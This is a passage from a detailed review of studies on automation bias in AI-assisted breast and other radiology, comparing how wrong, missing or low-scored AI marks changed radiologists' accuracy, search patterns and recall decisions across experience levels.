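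Confidence rose much more than agreement. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 went from 70.0% to 81.3%. In 325 readings, the residents changed only their confidence. They attributed 271 of these changes to trusting the AI over their own first judgment and just 18 to the AI pointing out something they had overlooked. When they changed the category, the two reasons were about equally common, with 70 changes attributed to trust and 79 to overlooked findings. Cîrlig and colleagues suggest that the confidence-only changes may reflect passive reassurance, although some of the increase in confidence may come from seeing the same images a second time.

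The residents changed the category most often when they were unsure: in 27.0% of readings with an initial confidence of 2, but only 3.6% of those with a confidence of 5. This fits the suggestion from Cologne that less confident readers are more open to influence. But uncertain readings are also more likely to be wrong, so some of this willingness to change was sensible.

### Why 9.7% and 19.8% are not rival estimates

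Dratsch and colleagues measured how often readers were right when the AI was wrong, whereas Cîrlig and colleagues counted how often readers changed their minds, whether the AI was right or wrong. In most of the readings in the Cîrlig study, the product found nothing, so a resident who had already chosen category 1 or 2 had no reason to reconsider. The 9.7% figure also combines useful changes with harmful ones.

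Cîrlig and colleagues did not plant errors or sort the product's outputs into right and wrong, so their study has no equivalent of the 19.8% figure. The closest is the 80 readings (3.6% of the total) that moved away from the experts' category. The residents did not do a second unaided reading, so those 80 include changes that would have occurred without AI.

The readers' tasks also differed. In Cologne the AI proposed a category, which the reader could adopt as it was. In Craiova it gave a level of suspicion, which the resident had to translate into a category, and the resident could also see their own earlier answer. Cîrlig and colleagues warn that this answer may have anchored the resident, in which case 9.7% understates how much the AI would change a fresh reading. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that automation bias is small with real products. The Cologne figures can't predict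 how many mistakes a real product would cause, since that depends on how often the product is wrong.

### Misleading risk estimates in written cases

The 2026 simulation with residents avoids one weakness of the Cologne experiment, in which the cases with right and wrong suggestions may have differed in difficulty. For *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, researchers in Ankara used ChatGPT to write 15 breast imaging cases (five benign, five intermediate and five malignant), which two radiologists checked and corrected. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each of the 20 residents saw one randomly assigned version of each case, so different residents read the same cases with right and wrong estimates.

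Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology. Besides a BI-RADS category, they chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening:

| Correct answers | Right AI estimate | Wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, BI-RADS category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
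| Early-stage residents, next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents, BI-RADS category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced residents, next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents did worst in the malignant cases, where mistakes matter most. They chose the correct next step in 23 of 25 answers when the estimate was right and in 12 of 25 when it was wrong. The advanced residents gave 22 correct answers when the estimate was right and 24 when it was wrong.

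When the AI's estimate was wrong, the advanced residents' median confidence in it was 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 5 when it was right. The early-stage residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. They seem to have had some doubt about the wrong estimates but often followed them anyway.

A reader can also give the correct category but recommend the next step that fits the AI's wrong estimate. This happened in 19.4% of the answers that gave the correct category when the AI's estimate was wrong. An experiment that records only the BI-RADS category would miss these errors.

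The simulation did not include unaided answers either, so the fall from 23 correct answers to 12 reflects both the help from a right estimate and the harm from a wrong one. The cases were also written descriptions of abnormalities that someone had already found. Residents had to know what each description implied, which a breast rotation teaches. The advanced residents might have been less secure with real images, where they would first have to decide whether there was anything to describe.

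### Evidence that experience protects, and evidence that it does not

The brain-aneurysm study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gives better evidence that experience protects against AI errors, because its readers also assessed the same scans without AI. Three residents with at most a year in neuroradiology, three qualified radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists read 20 scans, 10 of which had a false mark from a commercial AI product. Before the first session, the readers saw five examples of correct marks, and the researchers told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

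As the earlier figures showed, false marks roughly doubled the number of readings in which the residents had some suspicion of an aneurysm, but had no net effect on the neuroradiologists. The qualified radiologists were in between. They had some suspicion in 12 of 30 readings without AI and 16 with it, a difference that chance could explain. The residents also recommended more follow-up MRI scans, for 9 of the 30 false findings without AI and 21 with it, whereas the neuroradiologists recommended them for 8 without AI and 6 with it.

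The residents also gained the most from correct marks. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while that of the more experienced readers was already above 90%. The residents' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although this could be chance because there were so few readings.

The neuroradiologists may have resisted the false marks because they were easy to check. All of the marks were on normal features of the blood vessels that these specialists see often, such as a loop or a slight widening where a branch begins. The study did not test aneurysms that the AI had missed, where there is no mark to check. Even experts who doubt a mark may not dismiss it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up such a finding for fear of legal consequences. Each group also had only three readers, too few to conclude much about neuroradiologists in general.

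Povyakalo and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in mammography, where the computer harmed the strongest readers. Their data came from an experiment with ImageChecker, an older program that marked suspicious regions. The 50 readers were 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians. The original analysis of the experiment had found no sign that the program affected stronger and weaker readers differently.

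To look for such a difference, Povyakalo and colleagues gave each reader a skill score from the unaided readings:

skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect reader scores 1, and a reader who can't tell cancers from normal mammograms scores 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two regression models that estimated the chance of a reader recalling a woman with cancer, given the reader's skill and how hard the cancer was to detect. One model used the readings made with the computer's marks and the other used the readings made without them, so the difference between their estimates is the computer's effect.

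For a reader with a skill of 0.51 and a cancer that 28% of readers missed unaided, the computer raised the chance of recall from 66% to 75%. For the most skilled reader and a cancer that half of the readers missed, the computer lowered the chance of recall from 74% to 51%.

The raw data show the same pattern. Without the computer, the six strongest readers found the difficult cancers in 40% of readings, compared with 29% for the other 44. With the computer, the six readers' rate fell by the 14.5 percentage points mentioned earlier, to about 26%, eliminating their advantage.

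Part of this loss may come from selecting the strongest readers by their unaided results. If those readers' lead on the difficult cancers had been pure luck, their result would have fallen to about 29% on a second reading even without a computer, which would account for 11 of the 14.5 points. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck explains much, but with only six readers and 15 difficult cancers, the loss could come from both luck and real harm. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 3 to 26 points.

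In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from the English screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. By Sánchez's account, these readers too found fewer cancers with AI than without it when the AI had missed them. Pesapane and colleagues suspect that older detection software failed partly because radiologists doubted first readings that were correct, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

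### How experts can resist more and still lose as much

A wrong AI suggestion causes an error only if the reader would have been right without it and then abandons the right answer. Novices change their answers more readily than experts do, but fewer of their initial answers are correct.

The Cologne results can illustrate this with a deliberately crude model. Suppose that a reader adopts the AI's suggestion with probability *f*, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise gives the answer that he or she would have given unaided, which is right with probability *q*. Suppose also that the mammograms with right and wrong suggestions are equally difficult. Then:

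accuracy with right suggestions = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *q*

accuracy with wrong suggestions = (1 − *f*) × *q*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *f*. For the inexperienced readers, *f* is 79.7% − 19.8% = 59.9%, and *q* is then 19.8% divided by 40.1%, or about 49%. The same calculation for all three groups gives:

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
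| Chance of adopting the suggestion (*f*) | 60% | 57% | 37% |
| Chance of being right unaided (*q*) | 49% | 57% | 72% |
| Gain in accuracy from right suggestions | 30 points | 24 points | 10 points |
| Loss in accuracy from wrong suggestions | 30 points | 32 points | 26 points |

On these assumptions, the very experienced readers adopt suggestions much less often than the inexperienced ones, but wrong suggestions lower their accuracy almost as much. Right suggestions improve the inexperienced readers' accuracy much more. An AI that is right seven times in ten would therefore greatly improve the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy and leave the very experienced readers' accuracy roughly unchanged.

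Real readers are more discerning than the model assumes, rejecting absurd suggestions more often than believable ones. Experts are probably better at telling the two apart, which would reduce their loss of accuracy. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, the model also overstates how often readers followed the AI. Its estimate of the inexperienced readers' unaided accuracy is realistic, since residents in the study by Cîrlig and colleagues agreed exactly with the experts in 46.6% of their unaided readings.

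The results of Povyakalo and colleagues fit the same reasoning. The 44 weaker readers missed most of the difficult cancers unaided, so the computer could cause few additional misses. It correctly marked most of the easy cancers, which could help these readers find some that they would have missed. The six strongest readers found more of the difficult cancers unaided, so the computer could cause more misses among them, and it had marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers.

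Evidence from other kinds of imaging also suggests that less experienced readers gain more from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found this pattern in several studies, although many of the groups it compared had only one reader.

The evidence on losses in accuracy is less consistent. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, so experience protected readers more than the crude model implies. An Amsterdam mammography study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found no significant difference in errors by experience.

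*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, argues that junior doctors have the most to gain from a correct alert and the most to lose from a false one. But the emergency medicine specialists in the study improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases when they had AI, so qualified doctors can evidently change their answers a great deal when an image is hard to read. However, experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct advice that contradicts their first diagnosis, according to earlier research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026).

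Experience is a poor guide to how a particular radiologist will respond. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* covers 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays, a far larger sample than in any of the experiments on wrong suggestions. Neither years of experience, nor specialisation in chest imaging, nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted whether AI would help or harm a reader. The study measured the overall effect of AI, so it does not show whether experience matters when the AI is wrong. But individual differences were also large in Craiova, where the residents' experience differed by nine months at most. One resident changed 4.9% of categories and another 13.9%. One raised 14 categories and lowered 2, while another raised 7 and lowered 23.

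## Cancers the AI misses

In the Cologne experiment, the wrong answer was a category on the screen, which the radiologist could accept or reject. When an AI system overlooks a cancer, the radiologist usually has nothing to reject. The image has no marks, or has marks somewhere else, as do many images from healthy women. Readers who have learned that unmarked images are nearly always normal may search such an image less thoroughly, and may dismiss a faint abnormality because the software has not marked it.

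### An older program that left cancers unmarked

Researchers found this effect by accident. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues wanted to know how often readers miss the cancers that a computer misses. (CAD, computer-aided detection, is the usual name for the older programs.) The 50-reader experiment with ImageChecker included only about 16 such cancers, so they assembled a new set of 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. ImageChecker had marked the cancer correctly in 10 of the 30, marked only other areas in 11, and marked nothing in 9.

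Twenty readers from the earlier experiment read the new set with the program's marks. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, compared with an average of 76% in the earlier experiment. Either the program had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out, Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other readers to assess the same mammograms without the program, and these readers recalled 68% of the women with cancer. The difference was largest for cancers on images without any marks:

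| Mammograms | Number | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only other areas marked | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

Alberdi and colleagues classed six of the 30 cancers as probably invisible, based on ratings from six senior readers who looked at all 30 again knowing where each cancer was. Four of those six cancers were on unmarked images. When all six are excluded, readers found 33% of the remaining cancers on unmarked images with the program and 54% without it. The gap is still 21 points, but it is based on five cancers.

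The two groups also had different readers, and Alberdi and colleagues could not assign them at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with the program were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. The readers with the program did 9 points worse even on the cancers it had marked correctly, and they recalled slightly fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance lowered their results by 9 points on every kind of cancer, the program's failures account for about 16 of the 25 points lost on unmarked images and about 4 of the 13 lost on images with misplaced marks. This rough subtraction suggests that an image with no marks misled readers more than one with marks in the wrong place.

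The readers' earlier experience with ImageChecker probably contributed. In the first experiment, each set of 60 mammograms had included only one or two unmarked cancers, along with 6 to 11 unmarked images of healthy women. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked images showed cancer, and nobody had warned the readers. Ten of them returned a questionnaire afterwards. Eight thought the new mammograms were at least as easy as the earlier ones. Five found the marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting, even though the program was much worse at finding cancer in the new set.

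Readers had some reason to rely on the absence of marks. An evaluation cited by Alberdi and colleagues found that ImageChecker placed about two marks on an average examination, so a mark was only weak evidence of cancer, while an image without marks was relatively reassuring. The manufacturer had designed the program to draw attention to areas that a reader might overlook, but the readers seem to have also used it to rule out cancer.

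### Failing to look, and looking without recalling

Radiologists also miss visible cancers when they read without AI. In *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, Gommers (2026) cites estimates that readers missed 14% to 35% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram, either because they did not notice the abnormality or because they misjudged it. A missing AI mark could lead to either error. A reader might stop searching too early, or might notice the abnormality but dismiss it because the software did not mark it. Requiring readers to examine the whole image would help prevent the first error but not the second.

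Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, looked for the two effects in the paper forms from the 50-reader experiment. Readers had drawn each area they considered worth noting and rated its suspicion from 1 to 5. An expert identified 82 malignant features in the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall, and ImageChecker had correctly marked 48 of them. Readers drew the other 34 features 4.7 percentage points less often with the program than without it, and were 3.7 points less likely to rate them 3 or higher. With the program, they drew the 48 correctly marked features 1.6 points more often and were 2.0 points more likely to rate them 3 or higher.

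This comparison is better controlled than the one from 2004, because the same people read the same mammograms both ways and in random order, but it shows a much smaller effect. One reason may be that many of these images still had a correct mark on another part of the same cancer.

Readers drew fewer of the unmarked features than before, so the absence of a mark may have led them to overlook some features rather than just rate them lower. The forms can't confirm this, because a reader may also look at a feature, judge it harmless and not draw it. The forms do show that counting recalls overstates how many cancers readers find. In about 13.5% of the recalls of women with these 45 cancers, the reader had picked out a different area as suspicious.

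An eye tracker provides some of the missing information. It uses a camera to record where the reader's gaze rests and for how long, and each such rest is a fixation. In early work on chest X-rays, which *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes, Kundel and Nodine used it to sort missed lung nodules into three groups:

| Type of error | What the eye tracker recorded | Share of missed nodules |
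|---|---|---|
| Search error | The gaze never rested on the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition error | The gaze rested there for less than 0.6 seconds | About 25% |
| Decision error | The gaze rested there for longer, but the radiologist did not report the nodule | About 45% |

In about 70% of the misses, then, the radiologist had looked at the nodule. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the split closer to a third each, and cites studies of breast and bone images as well as lungs. The proportions depend partly on the gaze times researchers use to separate the types of error. *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection* (2026) used a single cut-off of two seconds and found that 37 of 75 liver metastases were prone mainly to search errors and 38 to decision errors. A tumour missed after a one-second look would count as a decision error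 under the first scheme and a search error under the second.

When the AI fails to mark a cancer, readers might end their search too early, which should make search errors more common, or dismiss a cancer they have looked at, which should make decision errors more common. Eye tracking is better at detecting search errors, because a reader whose gaze never came near a cancer very probably did not examine it. A long fixation on a cancer shows that the reader looked at it, but not why the reader dismissed it. To attribute a decision error to the AI, researchers also need to know how the same reader judged the same cancer without AI.

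### Experienced readers with current software

Taib and colleagues used eye tracking in a study where ten NHS readers assessed the same 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial product from Lunit. The researchers chose mammograms on which the product made many mistakes. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women. Biopsy results or three years of follow-up showed who had cancer.

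For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A typical reader found 10 of the 14 unaided and only five or six with the AI. Most of these experienced readers had found most of the cancers in their first reading, without AI.

All ten readers used the AI in the second round, so part of the fall could come from the order. But Soh and colleagues found no change in median sensitivity when readers simply repeated a test, so repetition is unlikely to explain a loss of 32 points. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues list other limits: they tested a single product, few of the mammograms were true negatives, and the readers had little experience of working with AI. Readers who know a product well might have learned which cancers it tends to miss, or they might trust it more.

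The readers' gaze changed much less than their decisions. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it (p = 0.03), or about one fewer in a 30-second reading. The eyes normally fixate on something new two or three times a second, so these counts presumably include only sustained pauses on particular areas.

Press reports disagree about which cases showed a second finding, a slight drop in the average length of individual fixations from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports it for cancers that the AI missed. Taib and colleagues, in their abstract, report it for healthy women whom the AI had marked, as does Hall, who quotes the researchers' view that readers gave false marks "a quicker, more superficial review". When the AI's output was right, gaze did not change.

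Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as a sign that readers searched less and so missed cancers. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, goes further, saying that the visual search "itself contracted". The drop in fixation rate is too small to support that claim. It was about 6%, while the typical reader missed nearly half of the cancers they had found unaided. The rate also covers the whole examination, so it does not show whether readers looked at the cancer. A reader who looked at the tumour, noticed that the AI had not marked it and moved on would also make fewer fixations. The results are at least as consistent with readers looking at the cancers and dismissing them as with readers failing to look at them.

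*Radiology* published two editorials with the study. In one, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that radiologists used to an AI that performs well may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the AI worse. The questionnaires from 2004 give this some support. Four of the ten readers who answered thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although the proportion was much larger. In the other editorial, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston argued that evaluation should cover the whole diagnostic system, not just the algorithm. An algorithm's sensitivity does not measure how many of its missed cancers a radiologist will still find.

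### Why false marks led to fewer recalls

Taib and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict automation bias. Among the 14 healthy women the AI had marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. A typical reader would have recalled 11 of these women unaided but only eight or nine after seeing the false marks.

The likely explanation is that many of the marks had low scores. The product marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and a score of 10 indicates only faint suspicion. AuntMinnie shows one of the healthy women, whose mammogram had two marks with a score of 35 on the left breast and one with a score of 10 on the right. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, and two did with it. The AI's output for this woman was a false positive by the study's definition, but it seems to have reassured the readers.

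Other experiments can help test this explanation. ImageChecker's marks had no scores, so if low scores reassure readers, its false marks should have made readers more suspicious. They did in the 2008 analysis, where readers rated harmless areas as suspicious 4.9 percentage points more often when they could see ImageChecker's marks on them. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center says a low score "likely reassured radiologists" in a Dutch experiment. One woman in that experiment had no cancer and an AI score under 40, and 7 of the 12 radiologists would have recalled her when they read without AI.

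One possible explanation is that the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would reduce recalls of both healthy women and women with missed cancers. Another is that the marks reassured them about the rest of the breast, so that a reader who was worried about one area dropped it because the AI had marked another. Comparing false marks with high and low scores would help to separate the two, since only the first predicts that high-scoring false marks will not reassure readers.

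Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should set thresholds to minimise missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. But if readers dismiss those marks because of their low scores, lowering the threshold helps less, because a newly marked cancer would also have a low score, such as 12, and readers may dismiss it too. Readings with more marks also take longer. The median was 25 seconds when the AI displayed no marks and 34 seconds when it displayed four or more.

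### Which cancers readers gave up

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also tested Lunit software, in Stockholm, on a much larger set of mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women. Three radiologists followed Swedish screening practice, with two separate readings of each examination and a consensus discussion of any that either reader flagged. The AI again marked regions with a score of 10 or more, but it classified an examination as positive only at 40 or above, the threshold at which its specificity matched that of an average screening radiologist. An examination with a score of 35 was therefore classified as negative even though the AI had marked a region on the image.

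| | Women with cancer recalled (sensitivity) | Healthy women not recalled (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 307 of 379 (81%) | 255 of 379 (67%) |
| Radiologists with AI | 284 of 379 (75%) | 326 of 379 (86%) |
| AI alone, threshold 40 | 261 of 379 (69%) | 364 of 379 (96%) |

On both measures, the radiologists' results with AI fell between their unaided results and those of the software. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without it, and recalled 16 that they had missed without it.

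The published counts imply that the AI produced most of these gains in the consensus discussion and most of these losses before it, where a consensus procedure can't correct them. Without AI, at least one reader flagged 318 of the cancers, and the discussion dismissed 11 of those. With AI, the readers flagged 295, and the discussion again dismissed 11. Only five readings of women with cancer changed from negative to positive, so at most 5 of the 16 gains were cancers that neither reader had flagged before. The other gains must be the 11 cancers that the first discussion had dismissed. By the same arithmetic, neither reader flagged 28 of the 39 lost cancers when using AI, and the discussion dismissed the other 11.

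Of the 174 changes in individual readings, 168 were from positive to negative. Most of these involved findings that the radiologist had rated 3 on a scale resembling BI-RADS. The first readers changed 30% of the findings they had rated 3 to negative, and the second reader changed 48%. The first readers changed only 2 of the 106 findings they had rated 4 or 5, and the second reader 5 of 50. The paper is inconsistent about which reader was more experienced, so the difference between them can't show whether experience protects radiologists from being misled by the AI.

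The type of abnormality mattered too. Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium that appear as bright dots. An asymmetry is a patch of dense tissue in one breast with no counterpart in the other, and in an architectural distortion the tissue looks pulled out of shape although there is no definite mass. In this table, one mammogram can count in several rows:

| Sign that the radiologist had seen | Given up by the first readers | Given up by the second reader | Cancers among the readings given up |
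|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | 8% | 8% | 12 of 17 |
| Mass | 16% | 13% | 29 of 73 |
| Asymmetry | 23% | 19% | 4 of 34 |
| Architectural distortion | 29% | 17% | 10 of 46 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that wrong AI information was more likely to make readers give up subtle signs, such as distortions and asymmetries. Their counts show only that readers gave up these signs most readily, and readers were usually right to do so. Readers rarely gave up microcalcifications, but when they did, most of the women had cancer. Comparing how easily readers abandon a real cancer with each sign would also require the number of cancers among all the readings that showed that sign.

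With AI, the radiologists recalled fewer invasive cancers, and the drop was larger for small tumours. The number recalled fell from 134 to 119 for cancers of up to 15 mm and from 134 to 128 for larger ones. This difference matters because screening is largely meant to find cancers while they are small.

The losses may be partly due to the test set, in which half of the women had cancer. The radiologists were not told this, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that they gradually realised it and lowered their threshold for recall. They recalled unusually many women when reading without AI, so they had more recalls to drop when reading with it. Even with AI, their sensitivity was 14 percentage points higher than the 61% in the original screening, although the original radiologists could also see biopsy histories and reported symptoms.

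The radiologists also read faster with AI, averaging 13 seconds instead of 21 for the two readings of an examination. This could mean that they searched less, but the AI session came second, which may also explain the speed, and the researchers did not track their eye movements.

### Looking at less of the breast and finding more

The Dutch experiment had more favourable results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, both with and without an AI product called Transpara. Transpara displayed a risk category for each examination, and the radiologist could click a button to see marks with scores.

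| | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | No |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Share of the breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Time before the first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | No |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |

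With the AI, the radiologists became better at telling women with cancer from healthy women, although the separate gains in sensitivity (p = 0.06) and specificity could be due to chance. They spent about a second longer on the lesions and covered about a seventh less of the breast, but they did not look at the lesions any sooner. Gommers and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, suggest this may be because the radiologists began with their usual search and turned to the marked regions only after clicking the button.

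Gommers and colleagues also sorted the missed cancers into search, recognition and decision errors. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that none of the three differed significantly between readings with and without AI. This comparison is needed to separate failing to look from looking and dismissing, but it could have detected only a large effect because the groups were small. Radiologists missed cancers in 165 readings without AI and 115 with it, and these were split among the three error types. The result also covers all missed cancers, whether or not the AI had marked them.

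The mix of cases probably explains most of the disagreement with Taib and colleagues, who deliberately chose mammograms so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. In the Dutch set, the AI alone did better than radiologists using it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, so it can't have missed many cancers. Suppose it missed 6 of the 75, and the radiologists' sensitivity for those six fell by 32 points. Their overall sensitivity would have dropped by only about 2.6 points, which better results on the other 69 could easily have offset. An experiment can therefore find a clear average benefit even if using the AI makes radiologists miss many of the few cancers it overlooks.

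In an editorial on the Dutch study, Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School wrote that the readers "could have had more faith in this AI". He is right on average, since copying the AI would have improved their results, but a reader who follows it more closely also misses more of the cancers that only a human would have found. Wolfe also noted that only about 0.4% of women in North American screening have cancer and that readers miss more of what they rarely see. The narrower search might therefore cause readers to miss a larger share of cancers in practice than it did in a test where half the women had cancer.

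AI marks do not always narrow the search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot experiment with chest X-rays, found that radiologists reached the lesion sooner and looked at it for longer when they could see the computer's marks. They also spent more time on each image and looked at more of the lungs. The experiment displayed the marks during reading, whereas the Dutch radiologists had to ask for them.

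## False alarms and correct warnings that readers reject

Most findings that an AI system flags in screening are not cancer, so radiologists are usually right to reject them. But some of the warnings they reject are correct, and radiologists who reject correct warnings can also put too much trust in an image the AI leaves unmarked.

### An AI system as the first reader

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, compared how radiologists treat a first opinion from an AI system and one from a colleague. They used mammograms from 220 women in Strasbourg, 85 of whom had a total of 95 cancers. Five radiologists and the commercial AI system Breast-SlimView each read the mammograms and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists, with 3 to 18 years of experience, then read all 220 examinations as second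 readers. They saw one first reader's boxes and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. No conference followed, so the second reader's decision was final.

For each examination, the researchers chose at random whether to show the second reader the AI's boxes or a radiologist's, and whether to reveal their source. All the boxes looked alike, and the researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers.

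Replacing the human first reader with the AI made the final decisions less accurate:

| | Human first reader | AI first reader |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| First reader's specificity | 84.5% | 71.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Final specificity | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Final accuracy | 85.0% | 80.8% |

The AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did, and the second readers dismissed only some of them. Those that remained account for about three quarters of the lost accuracy. The rest of the loss comes from lower final sensitivity, even though the AI and the human first readers had found almost the same share of the cancers. The second readers dismissed 13 correct cancer marks, all made by the AI, which is enough to explain the lower sensitivity.

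Sossavi and colleagues then tested whether second readers respond differently to an AI's opinion than to a colleague's when both are right or both are wrong. In a regression model that held the correctness of the first reading constant, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high after an AI first reading as after a colleague's (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). As a hypothetical example, if radiologists corrected 40% of a colleague's errors, this odds ratio would mean they corrected about 59% of the AI's. Both results can be true because the AI made so many more errors that more remained even after radiologists corrected a larger share of them.

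The researchers interpret the second result as a sign that readers scrutinised the AI more closely. It could also mean that the AI's errors were easier to spot, since the statistical model accounts for whether the first reading was wrong but not for how obviously wrong it was. Comparing AI and human errors only where the source was hidden would help to separate the two explanations. One author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the product. The company has no reason to exaggerate the drop in accuracy, but the more flattering interpretation of the readers' behaviour deserves some caution.

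The paper also tabulates first against second readings, counting each breast separately:

| First reading | Second reader kept it | Second reader changed it | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 303 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer missed | 32 | 20 | 38% |
| False alarm | 201 | 193 | 49% |
| Healthy breast correctly cleared | 943 | 55 | 6% |

The second readers corrected 213 errors and introduced 68. Nine in ten corrections removed a false alarm. The 49% is approximate because the table does not quite match the paper's other figures. It shows false alarms in 28% of first readings of healthy breasts, which is the AI's rate, but an even mix of AI and human first readings should give about 22%.

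The AI had correctly marked a cancer in roughly 155 of these readings, and second readers dismissed about 8% of those marks. They dismissed none of their colleagues' correct marks. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses and subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. In seven cases the readers knew that the mark came from the AI, and in six they did not, so prejudice against AI does little to explain the dismissals. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that boxes of the wrong size or distraction by false alarms may have contributed.

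These readers recalled far more women than any screening programme would. Weighted to a cancer rate of 0.6%, their decisions correspond to 168 recalls per 1,000 screens with a human first reader and 208 with the AI. They had no earlier mammograms to compare, and more than a third of the women had cancer. Comparing the AI with human first readers is still fair because both groups faced the same conditions, but the correction rates may differ in a clinic.

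### Cancers that arbitrators turned down

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, examined rejected warnings on a much larger scale. They took past mammograms from about 45,600 women at two NHS centres in London and replaced the second reader's verdict with a Google system's. Some of the researchers were Google employees. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. The women's records covered the next 39 months, so the researchers could see which cancers were found between screens or at the next one.

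Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage on those later cancers:

| | Flagged before arbitration | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, two human readers | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Interval cancers, one human reader and AI | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers, two human readers | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Next-round cancers, one human reader and AI | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The arbitrators overruled the AI's recall of 93 women with cancer: 13 whose cancer the original screening had found, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with cancers found at the next round. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 recalls of women without cancer, so they made about 25 correct rejections for every wrong one.

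The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them, the AI had marked only other places, so arbitrators were right to dismiss the marks even though the women had cancer. The AI had marked only the cancer in 24 women, and both the cancer and other areas in 20. The remaining four had more than one cancer, of which the AI had marked one. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* calls for research on building specialists' trust in AI's ability to find early cancers. For the 36 women with only misplaced marks, more trust could have helped only by leading arbitrators to recall them for the wrong reason.

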